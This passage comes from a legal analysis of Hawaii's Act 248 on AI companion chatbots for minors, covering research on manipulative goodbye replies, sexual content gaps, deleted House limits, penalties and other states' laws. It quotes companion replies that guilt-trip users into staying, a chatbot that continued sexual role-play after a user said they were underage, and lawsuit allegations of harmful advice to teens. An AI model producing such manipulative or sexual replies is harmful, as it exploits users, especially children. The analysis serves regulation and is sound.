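De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and each received one of six replies. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

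| Type of reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time spent after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care." | | 16 seconds |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds |
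| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Physical restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. Another 3% ignored the goodbye, which the experiment did not test.)

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply did, but even the most effective one added only about 80 seconds. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to send extra replies to the other messages. Enjoyment wasn't why people stayed. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative message, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

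The participants were adults who had just started using the companion, so the experiment doesn't show how a 13-year-old would react after months of daily conversation. A later experiment found that the "one more thing" message worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, which suggests that it works even without a deep attachment.

The results also give a reason to regulate instead of relying on companies' own interests. When De Freitas and colleagues showed people the same messages, the clingy and coercive ones made them more likely to say they would quit the app or warn others about it. The "one more thing" message, which held people longest, made them no more or less likely to say so than a neutral reply did. A company therefore has little commercial reason to stop using it.

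#### What the rule covers

All the tactics in the table probably violate the rule if the user is a known minor. "I want to say one more thing" is the least obvious case because it doesn't criticize the user for leaving, but its only function after a goodbye is to delay the user's exit.

The rule also covers a companion that says "Dinner can wait" when a child mentions being called to the table, because the minor doesn't have to say goodbye first. "Disengagement" is broad enough to include deleting the app. When Rauh and colleagues told Nomi they were going to delete it, it replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss them deeply.

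Making a conversation interesting, for instance by ending a chapter of a story on a cliffhanger, gives a child a reason to stay but doesn't discourage the child from leaving. Notifications are harder to classify. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues studied encouraged users to return regularly, for instance by expressing worry after an absence. An operator could argue that a message such as "I've been so lonely since you left" encourages a return and doesn't discourage an exit, because the user has already left. An enforcer could answer that it makes the next exit harder.

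#### What "not allow" requires

Suppose 10,000 known minors say goodbye to a companion every day, every reply would be clingy without safeguards, and the operator's safeguards stop 99.9% of those replies. Ten would still get through each day. The operator would have a good defense under a reasonable-measures standard, but each of the ten could be a violation under "not allow".

The operator would have a weak argument that it did not "allow" something it tried hard to prevent, because the next duty in the list requires "reasonable measures" instead. The last House draft, published by the Hawaii Legislature, required only reasonable measures against "pressure to continue interacting", so the conference committee made this protection stricter while deleting most of those around it.

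When a known minor says goodbye, an operator can reduce the risk by having the software send a fixed message, such as "Bye! Take care," instead of a reply written by the model. This handles the clearest cases, but people often leave without saying goodbye. In the three sets of conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, only 12% to 23% contained a farewell. The operator therefore also needs to check notifications and ordinary replies for guilt or pressure. Flourish's score of zero suggests that a companion can avoid these messages, at least in short conversations.

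### Sexual content

The third duty requires reasonable measures to prevent a companion from:

- producing visual material of sexually explicit conduct;
- making direct statements that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct;
- making sexual comments directed at the minor's body or appearance, which the Act calls sexually objectifying the user.

The Act takes its definition of "sexually explicit conduct" from federal criminal law. The definition covers real or simulated intercourse, masturbation, bestiality, sadistic or masochistic abuse, and lascivious exhibition of the genitals, anus or pubic area. It doesn't cover a picture of two characters kissing.

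The biggest gap is in text. The first item covers only images and video, and the other two cover only statements about what the minor should do or how the minor looks. None of the three covers a companion that writes an explicit story about two fictional adults for a known 13-year-old. Other laws, such as those against giving pornography to minors, may still apply.

Role-play exposes the same gap. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of teenagers' overreliance on companions, includes a user's account of a chatbot that began flirting during role-play. After the user said they were underage, the chatbot continued with sexual language and unwanted physical contact "involving my character". A companion that narrates a sexual scene isn't directly telling the user to do anything, and a comment about a character's body isn't clearly about the user's. An enforcer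 could argue that the real target is a teenager playing a version of themselves, but the operator could plausibly dispute this.

Testing suggests that the problem has been common on at least one service. In 2025, the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative had adults talk to Character.AI's bots for 50 hours through accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions and classified 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation. Those categories are broader than the Act's three items, and the testing took place before Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors.

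In the audit by Rauh and colleagues, one app, Linky, accounted for 24 of the 32 instances of erotic or objectifying material. Some of its explicit messages came from senders who could have been either AI characters or people. This matters in Hawaii because the Act regulates what a companion generates, not what human users send each other.

### Tools for minors and parents

The fourth duty is to make tools available for minors "and their parents and guardians to manage the user's screen time and account settings". The Act doesn't specify which tools, but a daily time limit and a way to change the main settings seem to be the minimum.

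An operator doesn't have to turn any limit on by default. The conference committee's report says operators must make the tools available "automatically", but the Act doesn't use that word. Even if a court read that word into the Act, it would more naturally mean that parents don't have to ask for the tools than that the limits start switched on.

The Act also doesn't settle what happens when a parent and a teenager disagree. If a parent sets a one-hour limit and the teenager can raise it to five, the parent isn't really managing the teenager's use. A sensible design would treat the parent's limit as the maximum and let the teenager choose a lower one. Setting their own limit could help teenagers who want to cut down, like the adults in the Wellspent trial.

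The Act does not give parents a right to read their children's conversations with a chatbot. This protects children in unsafe homes, who may have no other private outlet. Parents can limit the hours a child spends on an app without seeing what the child wrote.

The main doubt is whether parents will use the tools. The clearest figures come from social media. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a Senate committee in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and about 200,000 parents used its Family Center, or one parent for every 100 teenage users. Parents might take more interest in a companion app, but these figures are discouraging for a protection that depends on parents.

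Parents can't control an app they don't know about. McClain and colleagues found that 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only about half of parents said their teenager did. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts by parents and teenagers, recorded parents' worries about sexual conversations, harmful advice and chatbots that always agree, as well as hours of nightly use. A screen-time limit reduces a child's exposure to the first three but doesn't change what the companion says.

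### What the conference committee removed

The last House draft required reasonable measures against four more kinds of output. The conference committee deleted them all.

| Deleted limit | What a companion might say | What Act 248 still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be human or sentient, unless a clear disclosure appears at the same time | "I have real feelings, just like you" | The AI notice for minors |
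| Claims to be capable of a romantic or sexual relationship | "I'm your boyfriend now" | Only the limits on sexual content |
| Manipulative techniques that foster long sessions or emotional dependency | "You don't need anyone but me" | The rules on rewards and on leaving |
| Appearing to provide professional mental health, medical or therapeutic services | "I'm diagnosing you with depression" | The ban on claiming to be designed for professional mental health care |

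The House draft also had an exception for polite or encouraging remarks, neutral help that didn't foster emotional attachment, and replies meant to keep someone safe. The committee deleted it too because it was no longer needed.

### A romantic chat with a known 15-year-old

Suppose an operator knows that a girl is 15 because she gave her real birth date. She tells a companion called Noa that she has a crush on it, and Noa plays along, but the conversation never becomes explicit. The operator shows a persistent disclaimer that Noa is AI.

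| What Noa writes | Act 248 | Last House draft |
|---|---|---|
| "I love you too. Let's be a couple." | Allowed | Reasonable measures required |
| "This is real for me. I feel it." | Probably allowed | Probably allowed if a clear disclosure of its non-sentience appeared at the same time |
| "Your friends don't understand you like I do." | Allowed, unless it discourages her from leaving | Reasonable measures required |
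| "You have a lovely smile." | Allowed, because the comment isn't sexual | Probably restricted as part of a romance |
| "You look so sexy in that photo." | Reasonable measures required | Reasonable measures required |
| "Going already? I'll cry all night." | Forbidden | Reasonable measures required |

Act 248 therefore lets Noa carry on the whole romance, provided that it avoids sexual comments and doesn't press the girl to stay when she wants to end a conversation. The operator's other duties still apply, so Noa must respond properly if she mentions self-harm. The state could also argue that a particular message was deceptive under its general consumer protection statute, but it would have no specific rule against romance to rely on. An operator that sells in other states may face such a rule there.

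### Whether the limits should have stayed

The best argument for keeping the limits is that the Act now regulates how a relationship with a companion ends but not how it forms. Rauh and colleagues found that characters expressed vulnerability and pining from the first conversations. That simulated attachment then became the pretext for acting hurt when the user wanted to quit. A child who has heard for months that a companion exists only for them may feel guilty about leaving, even if it says a cheerful goodbye.

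The children most likely to form these attachments may also be the least able to handle them. In the transcript experiment described earlier, participants who preferred the warm chatbot had more stress and poorer family relationships. The Office of Wellness and Resilience told legislators that children who had been abused or neglected were the most likely to seek connection from companions and the "least equipped to recognize manipulation".

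Several witnesses asked the House to keep the limits. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance said the limits came from HB 1782 and a new Washington law. Briana Harmon, who grew up in Waimea on the Big Island, told legislators that many in her generation were turning to AI companions out of loneliness, and that the products were built to replace real relationships. The Department of Education supported keeping companion-style AI away from students under 18 altogether.

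The bill's limits were vague. The attorney general's office pointed out in April that it didn't define "emotional dependency", "emotional attachment", "romantic relationship" or "sexual relationship". The office supported the bill and saw a "strong government interest" in protecting minors from manipulative design. It suggested definitions, which the House adopted.

Those definitions didn't solve the problem. They described emotional dependency as "excessive emotional reliance" but set no threshold for what was excessive. Emotional attachment was any "sustained bond that develops through repeated interaction", which covers a bond with a friendly tutor as well as one with a manipulative companion. A romantic relationship had to rest on attraction that "could potentially lead to a long-term intimate relationship", and a company could argue that attraction to software can't lead to one.

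The limits would also have fit poorly in a law that covers only products designed to simulate a sustained relationship. Barring those products from fostering a minor's emotional dependency comes close to banning them for minors, and a legislature that wants a ban should say so.

Some teenagers would object to such a restriction. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* reports that users supported stronger protection for minors but criticized restrictions that also removed comfort and creative role-play. The Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that a 16-year-old and a 7-year-old use the internet very differently. It proposed protecting only children under 13, which would have left out most of the teenagers in these surveys.

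The evidence that companionship itself harms minors is still weak. Gallup found a link between companionship and loneliness, but either could cause the other, and 93% of the young people it surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship. The evidence on manipulative goodbyes is much stronger, which may be a reason to regulate those first. But that doesn't justify treating all four deleted limits alike. Operators can recognize a companion that calls itself a child's boyfriend or claims to have feelings far more easily than they can measure "excessive" reliance. The legislature could have kept the limits on romance and sentience with tighter definitions, and replaced the dependency clause with a list of specific tactics, such as telling a child to rely on the companion instead of friends.

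## Enforcing the law and calculating penalties

The penalties for violating Act 248 come from Hawaii's general consumer protection statute, because subsection (f) makes any violation an unfair or deceptive act or practice under section 480-2 of that statute. An operator can owe $500 to $10,000 for each violation, with no overall cap, so the total depends mostly on how a court counts violations. The Act doesn't specify how to count them.

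### Who enforces the Act and what they can seek

Section 480-2 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes lets the attorney general and the director of the Office of Consumer Protection sue over unfair or deceptive practices. The director does not report to the attorney general, and section 480-20 gives the two "concurrent jurisdiction", so either can bring a case.

The law firm Kelley Drye's *State AGs and Consumer Protection* summarizes a webinar in which officials from both offices described how they work. The consumer office collects complaints from the public and can issue subpoenas, request documents and compel witnesses to appear. The state doesn't have to give notice before it sues, and its claims have no time limit. Act 248 also doesn't give operators time to fix a violation, so a company may be sued without warning.

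The remedies below come from the Hawaii Revised Statutes sections titled *Civil penalty*, *Additional civil penalties for consumer frauds committed against elders*, *Injunction by attorney general* and *Penalty*, and from the section on restitution.

| Remedy | Section | Amount or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | 480-3.1 | $500 to $10,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation |
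| Added penalty for harm to elders | 480-13.5 | Up to $10,000 more per violation |
| Injunction | 480-15 | A court order to stop the violation |
| Penalty for disobeying an injunction | 480-15.1 | $500 to $10,000 per violation, or per day if the failure continues |
| Restitution | 487-14 | Repayment to consumers, and up to the same amount again for elders |

The $500 minimum is mandatory. The added penalty for violations that target or injure someone aged 62 or over is optional. A court has to consider, among other things, whether the company knew or should have known that it was targeting an elder and whether age or poor health made that person more vulnerable.

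If a companion told 100 users over 62 that it was a licensed therapist, and the court treated each statement as one violation, the ordinary penalty would be $50,000 to $1 million, and the court could add up to another $1 million. The added penalty requires a violation, so it doesn't help elders who get no notice because the reasonable-person test doesn't require one. The section has no similar added penalty for violations involving children, although Act 248's strictest duties protect minors.

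### Why the state doesn't have to prove intent

Section 480-2 does not require proof of intent because the usual test for deception looks at a practice's effect on a reasonable consumer. Writing for the Hawaii Supreme Court in *State of Hawaiʻi, ex rel. Shikada v. Bristol-Myers Squibb Company*, Justice Eddins (2023) explained that a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and if it is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect their choices.

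A practice is also unfair, even if it is not deceptive, when it offends public policy, is unethical or oppressive, or substantially injures consumers.

Under Act 248, any violation "shall constitute" an unfair or deceptive practice, so the state probably doesn't have to prove that anyone was likely to be misled. An operator that left out a break reminder can't defend itself by showing that the teenager already knew the companion was a machine.

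The state must prove any state of mind that a duty specifies, such as knowledge of a minor's age or the intent behind unpredictable rewards. A company's good or bad faith also affects the size of the penalty.

### What the conference committee deleted

The last House draft had its own enforcement clause, which let the attorney general and the consumer office recover actual damages or a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. The draft capped the penalty at $1 million per operator. Both offices could also seek an injunction and reasonable attorneys' fees.

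The conference committee deleted the House draft's penalty clause, so the general penalties apply. Act 248 has no cap on total penalties, while the House draft had one that an operator would have reached at 1,000 violations. The maximum for each violation is ten times the House draft's figure and the minimum is half of it, so a company with only a few violations could pay less than it would have under that draft. Act 248 also omits the clause that expressly let the state recover attorneys' fees.

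The cap in the House draft might not have limited total penalties anyway. That draft also made violations unfair or deceptive practices and preserved remedies under other laws, and section 480-3.1 makes its penalties "cumulative" to those in other laws, so the state could have argued that it was entitled to the general penalties as well. A court might have rejected that argument because it would have made the cap pointless, but the question no longer arises because the cap was deleted.

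### Counting 20,000 missed reminders

Suppose an operator uses timed notices instead of a persistent disclaimer, and its software never sends the hourly break reminder. As a result, 2,000 known minors each miss ten reminders. The table shows three ways to count the violations.

| What counts as a violation | Number | Penalty under Act 248 | Penalty under the last House draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each missed reminder | 20,000 | $10 million to $200 million | $1 million (capped) |
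| Each minor | 2,000 | $1 million to $20 million | $1 million (capped) |
| The decision to leave out reminders | 1 | $500 to $10,000 | $1,000 |

The last row understates the likely penalty under Act 248 because each day of a violation counts separately. If a single decision left the reminders missing for 30 days, the penalty would be $15,000 to $300,000. For a full year, it would be $182,500 to $3.65 million.

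The Act's wording favors counting each missed reminder as a separate violation, because the operator must remind each known minor at least once per hour. The consumer office's director, Mana Moriarty, said in the webinar that penalties may apply per violation or per day, and that several violations can occur in one day. An operator would argue that one programming mistake caused all 20,000 omissions, and that the daily rule already makes a long-running mistake more expensive than a short one.

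If each reminder counts as a separate violation, even a lenient judge can't impose less than $10 million for an honest mistake, unless the judge finds the total unconstitutionally excessive. Counting one violation per minor would be a reasonable compromise, because the penalty would grow with the number of minors affected but not with the hours they spent chatting.

An operator that shows known minors a persistent disclaimer avoids this risk.

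### How courts counted violations in the Plavix case

Hawaii's courts faced the same problem in a case about Plavix, a blood thinner for heart patients. In 2014 the state sued the drug's makers, Bristol-Myers Squibb and Sanofi, alleging that they had failed to warn that it worked less well in people with certain genetic variants, particularly people of East Asian or Pacific Island ancestry. The state also accused them of suppressing research into this reduced effect.

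The first trial judge imposed a penalty of $834 million, or $1,000 for each of 834,012 prescriptions. The Hawaii Supreme Court threw out the penalty in March 2023 because the judge had decided before trial that the missing warning was material. The court upheld the finding that suppressing research was an unfair practice.

The Supreme Court's opinion also discussed the trial judge's comparison between an unlawful billboard, where a court should count the days it stays up, and thousands of unlawful mailers, where it should count each one. Eddins wrote that counting prescriptions made sense only if the missing warning mattered to patients, in which case each prescription without it was a new injury. Suppressing research was more like the billboard, so the penalty should depend on how long the suppression lasted.

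The second trial judge used both methods. In Hawaii First Circuit Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2024), the judge found that the missing warning was material and made three calculations:

- For deception, 834,012 prescriptions at $1,000 each came to about $834 million, split equally between the two companies.
- For unfair practices, about 4,100 days at $10,000 a day came to $41 million for each company, or $82 million.
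- The two amounts together came to about $916 million.

The companies had argued that the judge should count only prescriptions for patients whose genes made the drug less effective. The judge disagreed because the label had omitted the information for every patient. An AI companion operator would probably also fail if it argued that only a few of its 2,000 minor users had mistaken the companion for a person.

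The second penalty didn't stand either, because the companies settled before a higher court had decided their appeal (Insurance Journal, 2025). They agreed to pay $700 million, half each, according to the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Governor Green, Attorney General Lopez Announce $700 Million Settlement in Plavix Lawsuit* (2025). As a result, no higher court reviewed the second count. The 2024 order shows what one Hawaii judge was willing to do, but it doesn't bind other judges. The Supreme Court's comparison carries more weight, though the court left the final penalty to the retrial.

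#### Applying the comparison to Act 248

If courts follow the billboard and mailer comparison, the way they count will depend on which duty the operator violated.

| Violation | Likely count |
|---|---|
| Missing notice or reminder | Each notice or each minor |
| Claim to be a therapist | Each statement |
| Message discouraging a minor from leaving | Each message |
| No crisis protocol | Each day |
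| No tools for parents | Each day or each minor |
| Late annual report | Each day |

This could produce penalties that don't match the seriousness of the violation. An operator that had no crisis protocol from July 14, when the Act took effect, through December 5, 2026, would have 145 daily violations and owe $72,500 to $1.45 million. The operator with the broken reminder timer in the earlier example could owe at least $10 million. The state could reduce the mismatch by counting a violation for each user who mentioned suicide and got no referral.

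A judge can also account for the seriousness of a violation by choosing a penalty within the range. The judge in the second Plavix trial considered the companies' good or bad faith, the injury to the public, the profit from the violation, the authority of the enforcing agency and the companies' ability to pay. The judge also considered deterrence and how long the misconduct lasted. A start-up that reported and fixed its own mistake would have a good case for the minimum of $500 per violation, but these factors can't reduce the penalty below that.

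### The bar on private suits

Subsection (f) also provides that nothing in the section creates a private right of action to enforce it, or supports one "under any other law". The second part matters more, because chapter 480 already lets consumers sue over unfair or deceptive practices. Without the bar, consumers injured by a violation of Act 248 could have used that chapter. Under Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Suits by persons injured; amount of recovery, injunctions*, a consumer who wins gets $1,000 or three times their damages, whichever is greater, plus attorneys' fees. For elders, the minimum can be $5,000.

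The last House draft provided that "no person, including a consumer" could bring a private action, and it expressly overrode both section 480-2 and its own clause preserving other remedies. Act 248 only limits how courts may interpret the new section, so a family's lawyer might argue that the right to sue comes from chapter 480, not from Act 248, and that subsection (h) preserves it by making the Act's remedies cumulative. That argument will probably fail because the family would still be using a violation of Act 248 to support a claim under another law.

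A company that lost customers to a rival that ignored Act 248 might sue on a different basis. Under Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Remedies*, anyone who violates chapter 481B, which now contains Act 248, also engages in an unfair method of competition, and section 480-2 lets "any person" sue over such methods. Hotel employees have sued this way under another section of chapter 481B. But the company too would be relying on the violation to support a private suit.

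### What a harmed family can still plead

Subsection (h) preserves duties and remedies under other laws. Suppose an AI companion gives a suicidal 15-year-old dangerous advice and no crisis referral, and the child is seriously injured. The family can still sue for negligence or for a defective product, the kinds of claims Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI. Act 248's protection for developers whose models other companies build on covers only violations of the Act, so it doesn't block these claims.

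It is less clear whether the family could cite Act 248 in a negligence case. Plaintiffs often use a safety law to show what a careful company would have done. The operator would object that the Act can't "support" a private claim, and the family would reply that negligence law creates the claim and the Act is only evidence of the standard of care. The family would be safer also relying on expert testimony and evidence of the safeguards other companies use.

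The family could also sue under chapter 480 over a deception that doesn't depend on Act 248, such as an advertisement that falsely promised the companion was safe for teenagers. This claim would do little to compensate the child, because court decisions listed with the Hawaii Revised Statutes section on private suits hold that the section does not cover personal injury or mental distress and does not allow punitive damages. If the family had spent $120 on a subscription, they would receive the $1,000 minimum plus attorneys' fees, because three times $120 is only $360.

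The bar therefore limits families less than it seems to. Even without it, a claim under chapter 480 would have covered lost money but not a child's injury or death. To let families recover for those harms, the legislature would have had to create a separate right to damages, as the original version of HB 1782 did.

Families can also complain to the consumer office, which may seek restitution for them, but they don't receive the civil penalties. Governor Green said the Plavix money would go into the state's general fund.

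#### The Hawaii mother's suit against OpenAI

On October 13, 2026, a Hawaii mother filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children’s Data* (Maxwell, 2026) describes claims about data and parental consent but mentions none under Act 248.

The mother alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her 12-year-old daughter and 16-year-old son to share photos and details about their health, emotions and relationships. The daughter began with questions about dinner and homework, then shared selfies because she was worried about acne. The mother argues that OpenAI relies on children to obtain their parents' permission. She wants to represent US users who accepted ChatGPT's terms while under 18 and provided data from November 2022 onward. She is asking for a share of OpenAI's equity, or its cash value, based on how much data the company collected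 from each child.

Act 248 would be a poor basis for this suit even without the bar. It doesn't regulate data collection or require parental consent, and it applies only from July 14, 2026. The mother would also have to show that ChatGPT is an AI companion, although she does cite its memory and follow-up questions in her complaint.

### Should families be able to sue under the Act?

The Young People's Alliance and the Transparency Coalition objected to the bar on private suits. The main argument for their position is that two state offices can't pursue every violation. A parent may discover a harmful conversation long before an investigator does, and has a stronger reason to act on it. Private suits can also compensate an injured child, whereas penalties go to the state.

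The bar on private suits is also unusual within Hawaii's consumer law. Courts have described a policy of encouraging private suits under chapter 480, and have explained the $1,000 minimum as a response to the small losses consumers often suffer. Act 248 withholds that remedy for violations the legislature considered serious enough to regulate separately.

On the other hand, many of the Act's terms are unclear, and private suits could lead judges to disagree about what counts as an "emotion-based" question or when an operator is "reasonably certain" of a user's age. Two state offices that coordinate can apply such terms more consistently and choose not to pursue trivial mistakes. Companies afraid of private suits might also demand identification from every user, which the Act's findings discourage.

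The fear of ruinous class actions is less convincing, because chapter 480 already excludes the $1,000 minimum from class actions. If 2,000 families sued as a class over missed reminders, they would have to prove actual losses, which would usually be small or zero.

A narrower right to sue would have answered most of these objections. The legislature could have let families recover for actual injuries caused by violations of the crisis duties or the rule against discouraging a minor from leaving, and left the state to handle missed reminders and late reports. Having to prove that the violation caused the injury would have discouraged weak cases.

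### Whether the state has the capacity

Private parties cannot sue under Act 248, so enforcement depends on the two state offices. In its April testimony, the Office of Consumer Protection asked for $450,000 to hire a technologist, an attorney and an investigator. It said the technologist would help it collect evidence and ask the right questions about new technology. Act 248 provides no funding, so the office needs money from the state budget or has to use its existing staff.

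The office can easily find some violations, such as a missing disclaimer, without a specialist. But it needs the operator's logs to count missed reminders, and it may also need scores from the operator's age-prediction system to test whether the operator was reasonably certain of a user's age. The office can subpoena these records, but it needs someone with the expertise to interpret them.

The state can win a large settlement with outside help, as it did in the Plavix case, where a private Honolulu lawyer, Rick Fried, served as a special attorney general. But that litigation lasted nearly 12 years, and many children who use a companion today would be adults before a case that long ended. Private lawyers also have less reason to take a case against a small companion app than one worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

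The state could begin with smaller cases and ask for injunctions. A court order to add a crisis protocol would protect users sooner than a dispute over the number of violations. According to Kelley Drye, Attorney General Anne Lopez has made protecting young people a particular priority, which may make her office more willing to assign staff to these cases.

### Cases in other states

The Act's findings cite *New Mexico v. Meta* as evidence that states can hold technology companies responsible for addictive design. In March 2026, the jury in that case found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties under New Mexico's consumer protection laws.

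On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Hawaii was not among them. WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that all eight states accuse the company of violating state consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, the authorities or friends. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI* says that the state's suit accuses the company of deceiving residents about ChatGPT's safety.

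OpenAI disputes the allegations. It points to its version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which has parental controls and break reminders, and says teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT.

Hawaii could bring a similar case under section 480-2 without proving that ChatGPT is an AI companion. It would have to prove that OpenAI's conduct was deceptive or unfair, which can take years, as it did with Plavix. Under Act 248, the state would instead have to prove that the product is an AI companion and that the company violated the Act. The Act is the easier route against an app sold as a virtual girlfriend, but section 480-2 may be easier against a general-purpose assistant.

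## Designing one product for several states' laws

A companion app available in Hawaii is usually available in California and New York too, so its operator has to follow several states' laws at once. Tobey and colleagues counted 12 states with companion chatbot laws as of September 1, 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in the other nine states were due to take effect in 2027. California and New York have since enacted stricter laws for minors, but the total is still 12 because both states were already counted.

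Some counts are higher because they include other kinds of chatbots. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed enacted laws in 15 states in late August, adding Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. More laws may follow. The November 19 version of the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 bills in 37 states, including a Michigan bill that had passed one chamber.

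### Eight states compared

In the tables below, the entries for Hawaii, California and New York mostly follow the statutes. Those for the other five states are less certain because they follow summaries by Tobey and colleagues, Gluck and Fryc, and MultiState (*Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). A dash means the point is unclear from the summaries.

| State | Scope | Exemptions | Knowledge standard | Notice interval | Effective date |
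|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | AI companions, defined by three behaviors | No list | Knows or is reasonably certain | Known minors: persistent disclaimer, or at the start and hourly | July 14, 2026 |
| California | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | Business bots, limited game characters, simple voice assistants | Now: knows. From 2027: check ages or protect everyone | Now: known minors, every three hours. From July 2027: minors, "periodically" | January 1, 2026; new law January 1 and July 1, 2027 |
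| New York | Companions; under the new law, almost any conversational AI | Business and narrow uses | New law: age check before a user gets restricted features | Everyone: at the start and every three hours | November 5, 2025; new law January 1, 2027 |
| Washington | Companions | Business and narrow uses | Probably knows or has reason to know | Everyone: every three hours. Minors: hourly | January 1, 2027 |
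| Oregon | Companions | Business and narrow uses | Probably knows or has reason to know | Minors: every three hours | 2027 |
| Colorado | Bots that simulate human conversation | Business and narrow uses | Must estimate age | Everyone: every three hours | 2027 |
| Connecticut | Bots that simulate human conversation | Business and narrow uses | Probably knows or has reason to know | Everyone: every three hours. Minors: hourly | October 2026 or 2027 |
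| Georgia | Companions | Business and narrow uses | Must estimate age in some cases | Everyone: every three hours. Minors: possibly hourly | 2027 |

| State | Crisis duties | Limits for minors | Reporting | Private suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | Protocol, referral, evidence-based measurement | Rewards, pressure to stay, sexual content | Yearly from 2028 | No |
| California | Published protocol, referral, evidence-based measurement | Now: sexual content. From July 2027: 14 barred behaviors, time and memory limits | Yearly from July 2027 | Yes |
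| New York | Detection and referral | From January 2027: 12 barred features | None | None created |
| Washington | Protocol that also covers eating disorders | Sexual content, manipulation | – | Probably |
| Oregon | Protocol with further intervention if a user stays at risk | Sexual content, manipulation | – | Probably |
| Colorado | Protocol with escalation | Sexual content, simulated emotional dependence | – | – |
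| Connecticut | Protocol that also covers harm to others | No bot that is foreseeably capable of listed harms | – | – |
| Georgia | Protocol with escalation, also covers eating disorders | Sexual content, manipulation | – | – |

The summaries differ on two entries. Gluck and Fryc list hourly notices for minors in Georgia, but MultiState lists notices every three hours for everyone. Tobey and colleagues say Connecticut's law starts in 2027, while Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* gives October 1, 2026. An operator should assume the shorter interval and the earlier date until it has checked the statutes. Washington's date comes from Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

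The other four laws add little for an operator that already complies with those in the table. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use the same broad definition as Colorado and Connecticut, so they may cover chatbots that aren't companions. Idaho and Nebraska require three-hour reminders for minors, while Iowa and Rhode Island require them for everyone. Rhode Island imposes no extra duties toward minors, but it requires an operator's crisis protocol to cover imminent violence as well. Arizona would have been the thirteenth state, but Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed its bill in June.

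### California's two laws

California's first companion law, SB 243, covers a chatbot that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several interactions (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Hawaii's definition covers only chatbots that also ask unprompted questions about emotions. A general-purpose assistant that remembers its users but never asks such questions may therefore fall under California's law but not Hawaii's. Eichen and Leong expect California's definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots (*Adam's Law*, 2026).

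SB 243 exempts a video game character only if it sticks to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A voice assistant loses its exemption if it sustains a relationship or is likely to provoke an emotional response. Unlike Hawaii's law, SB 243 also requires a warning to all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

The second law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, is much more demanding. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), an operator must either determine each user's age or treat every user as a minor. On phones, operators will mostly rely on the age signal from the operating system or app store. When the signal can't establish a user's age, particularly in a web browser, the operator must use another method. California's proposed rules accept facial age estimation but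 not a user's own statement of their age, according to Eichen and Leong.

From July 1, 2027, an operator that admits minors must also use default settings that only a parent can change. These defaults turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations, and they limit a minor to one hour per session and two hours a day in total across all of the operator's companions.

The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behavior toward minors, including simulated romance, claims of sentience, excessive flattery and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The list also restricts attempts to diagnose or treat a minor, so it covers all four subjects that Hawaii's conference committee dropped. An operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion. It must also get an independent audit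 by January 1, 2029, but companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032.

Adam's Law seems to leave a gap in protections for minors in the first half of 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) removes SB 243's duties toward known minors on January 1, including the three-hour reminder and the limit on sexual content, but most of the replacement duties don't start until July 1. An operator that also serves Hawaii and New York has no reason to relax its protections during the gap, because both states will have rules for minors in force the whole time.

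### New York's twelve banned features

New York's original law covers users of all ages. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law) requires a companion to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. The attorney general enforces the law, and WSHU (2025) reported that the penalties help fund suicide prevention.

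On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that goes much further for minors. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans 12 "unsafe AI companion features", meaning features that at any point:

- suggest that the companion is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character;
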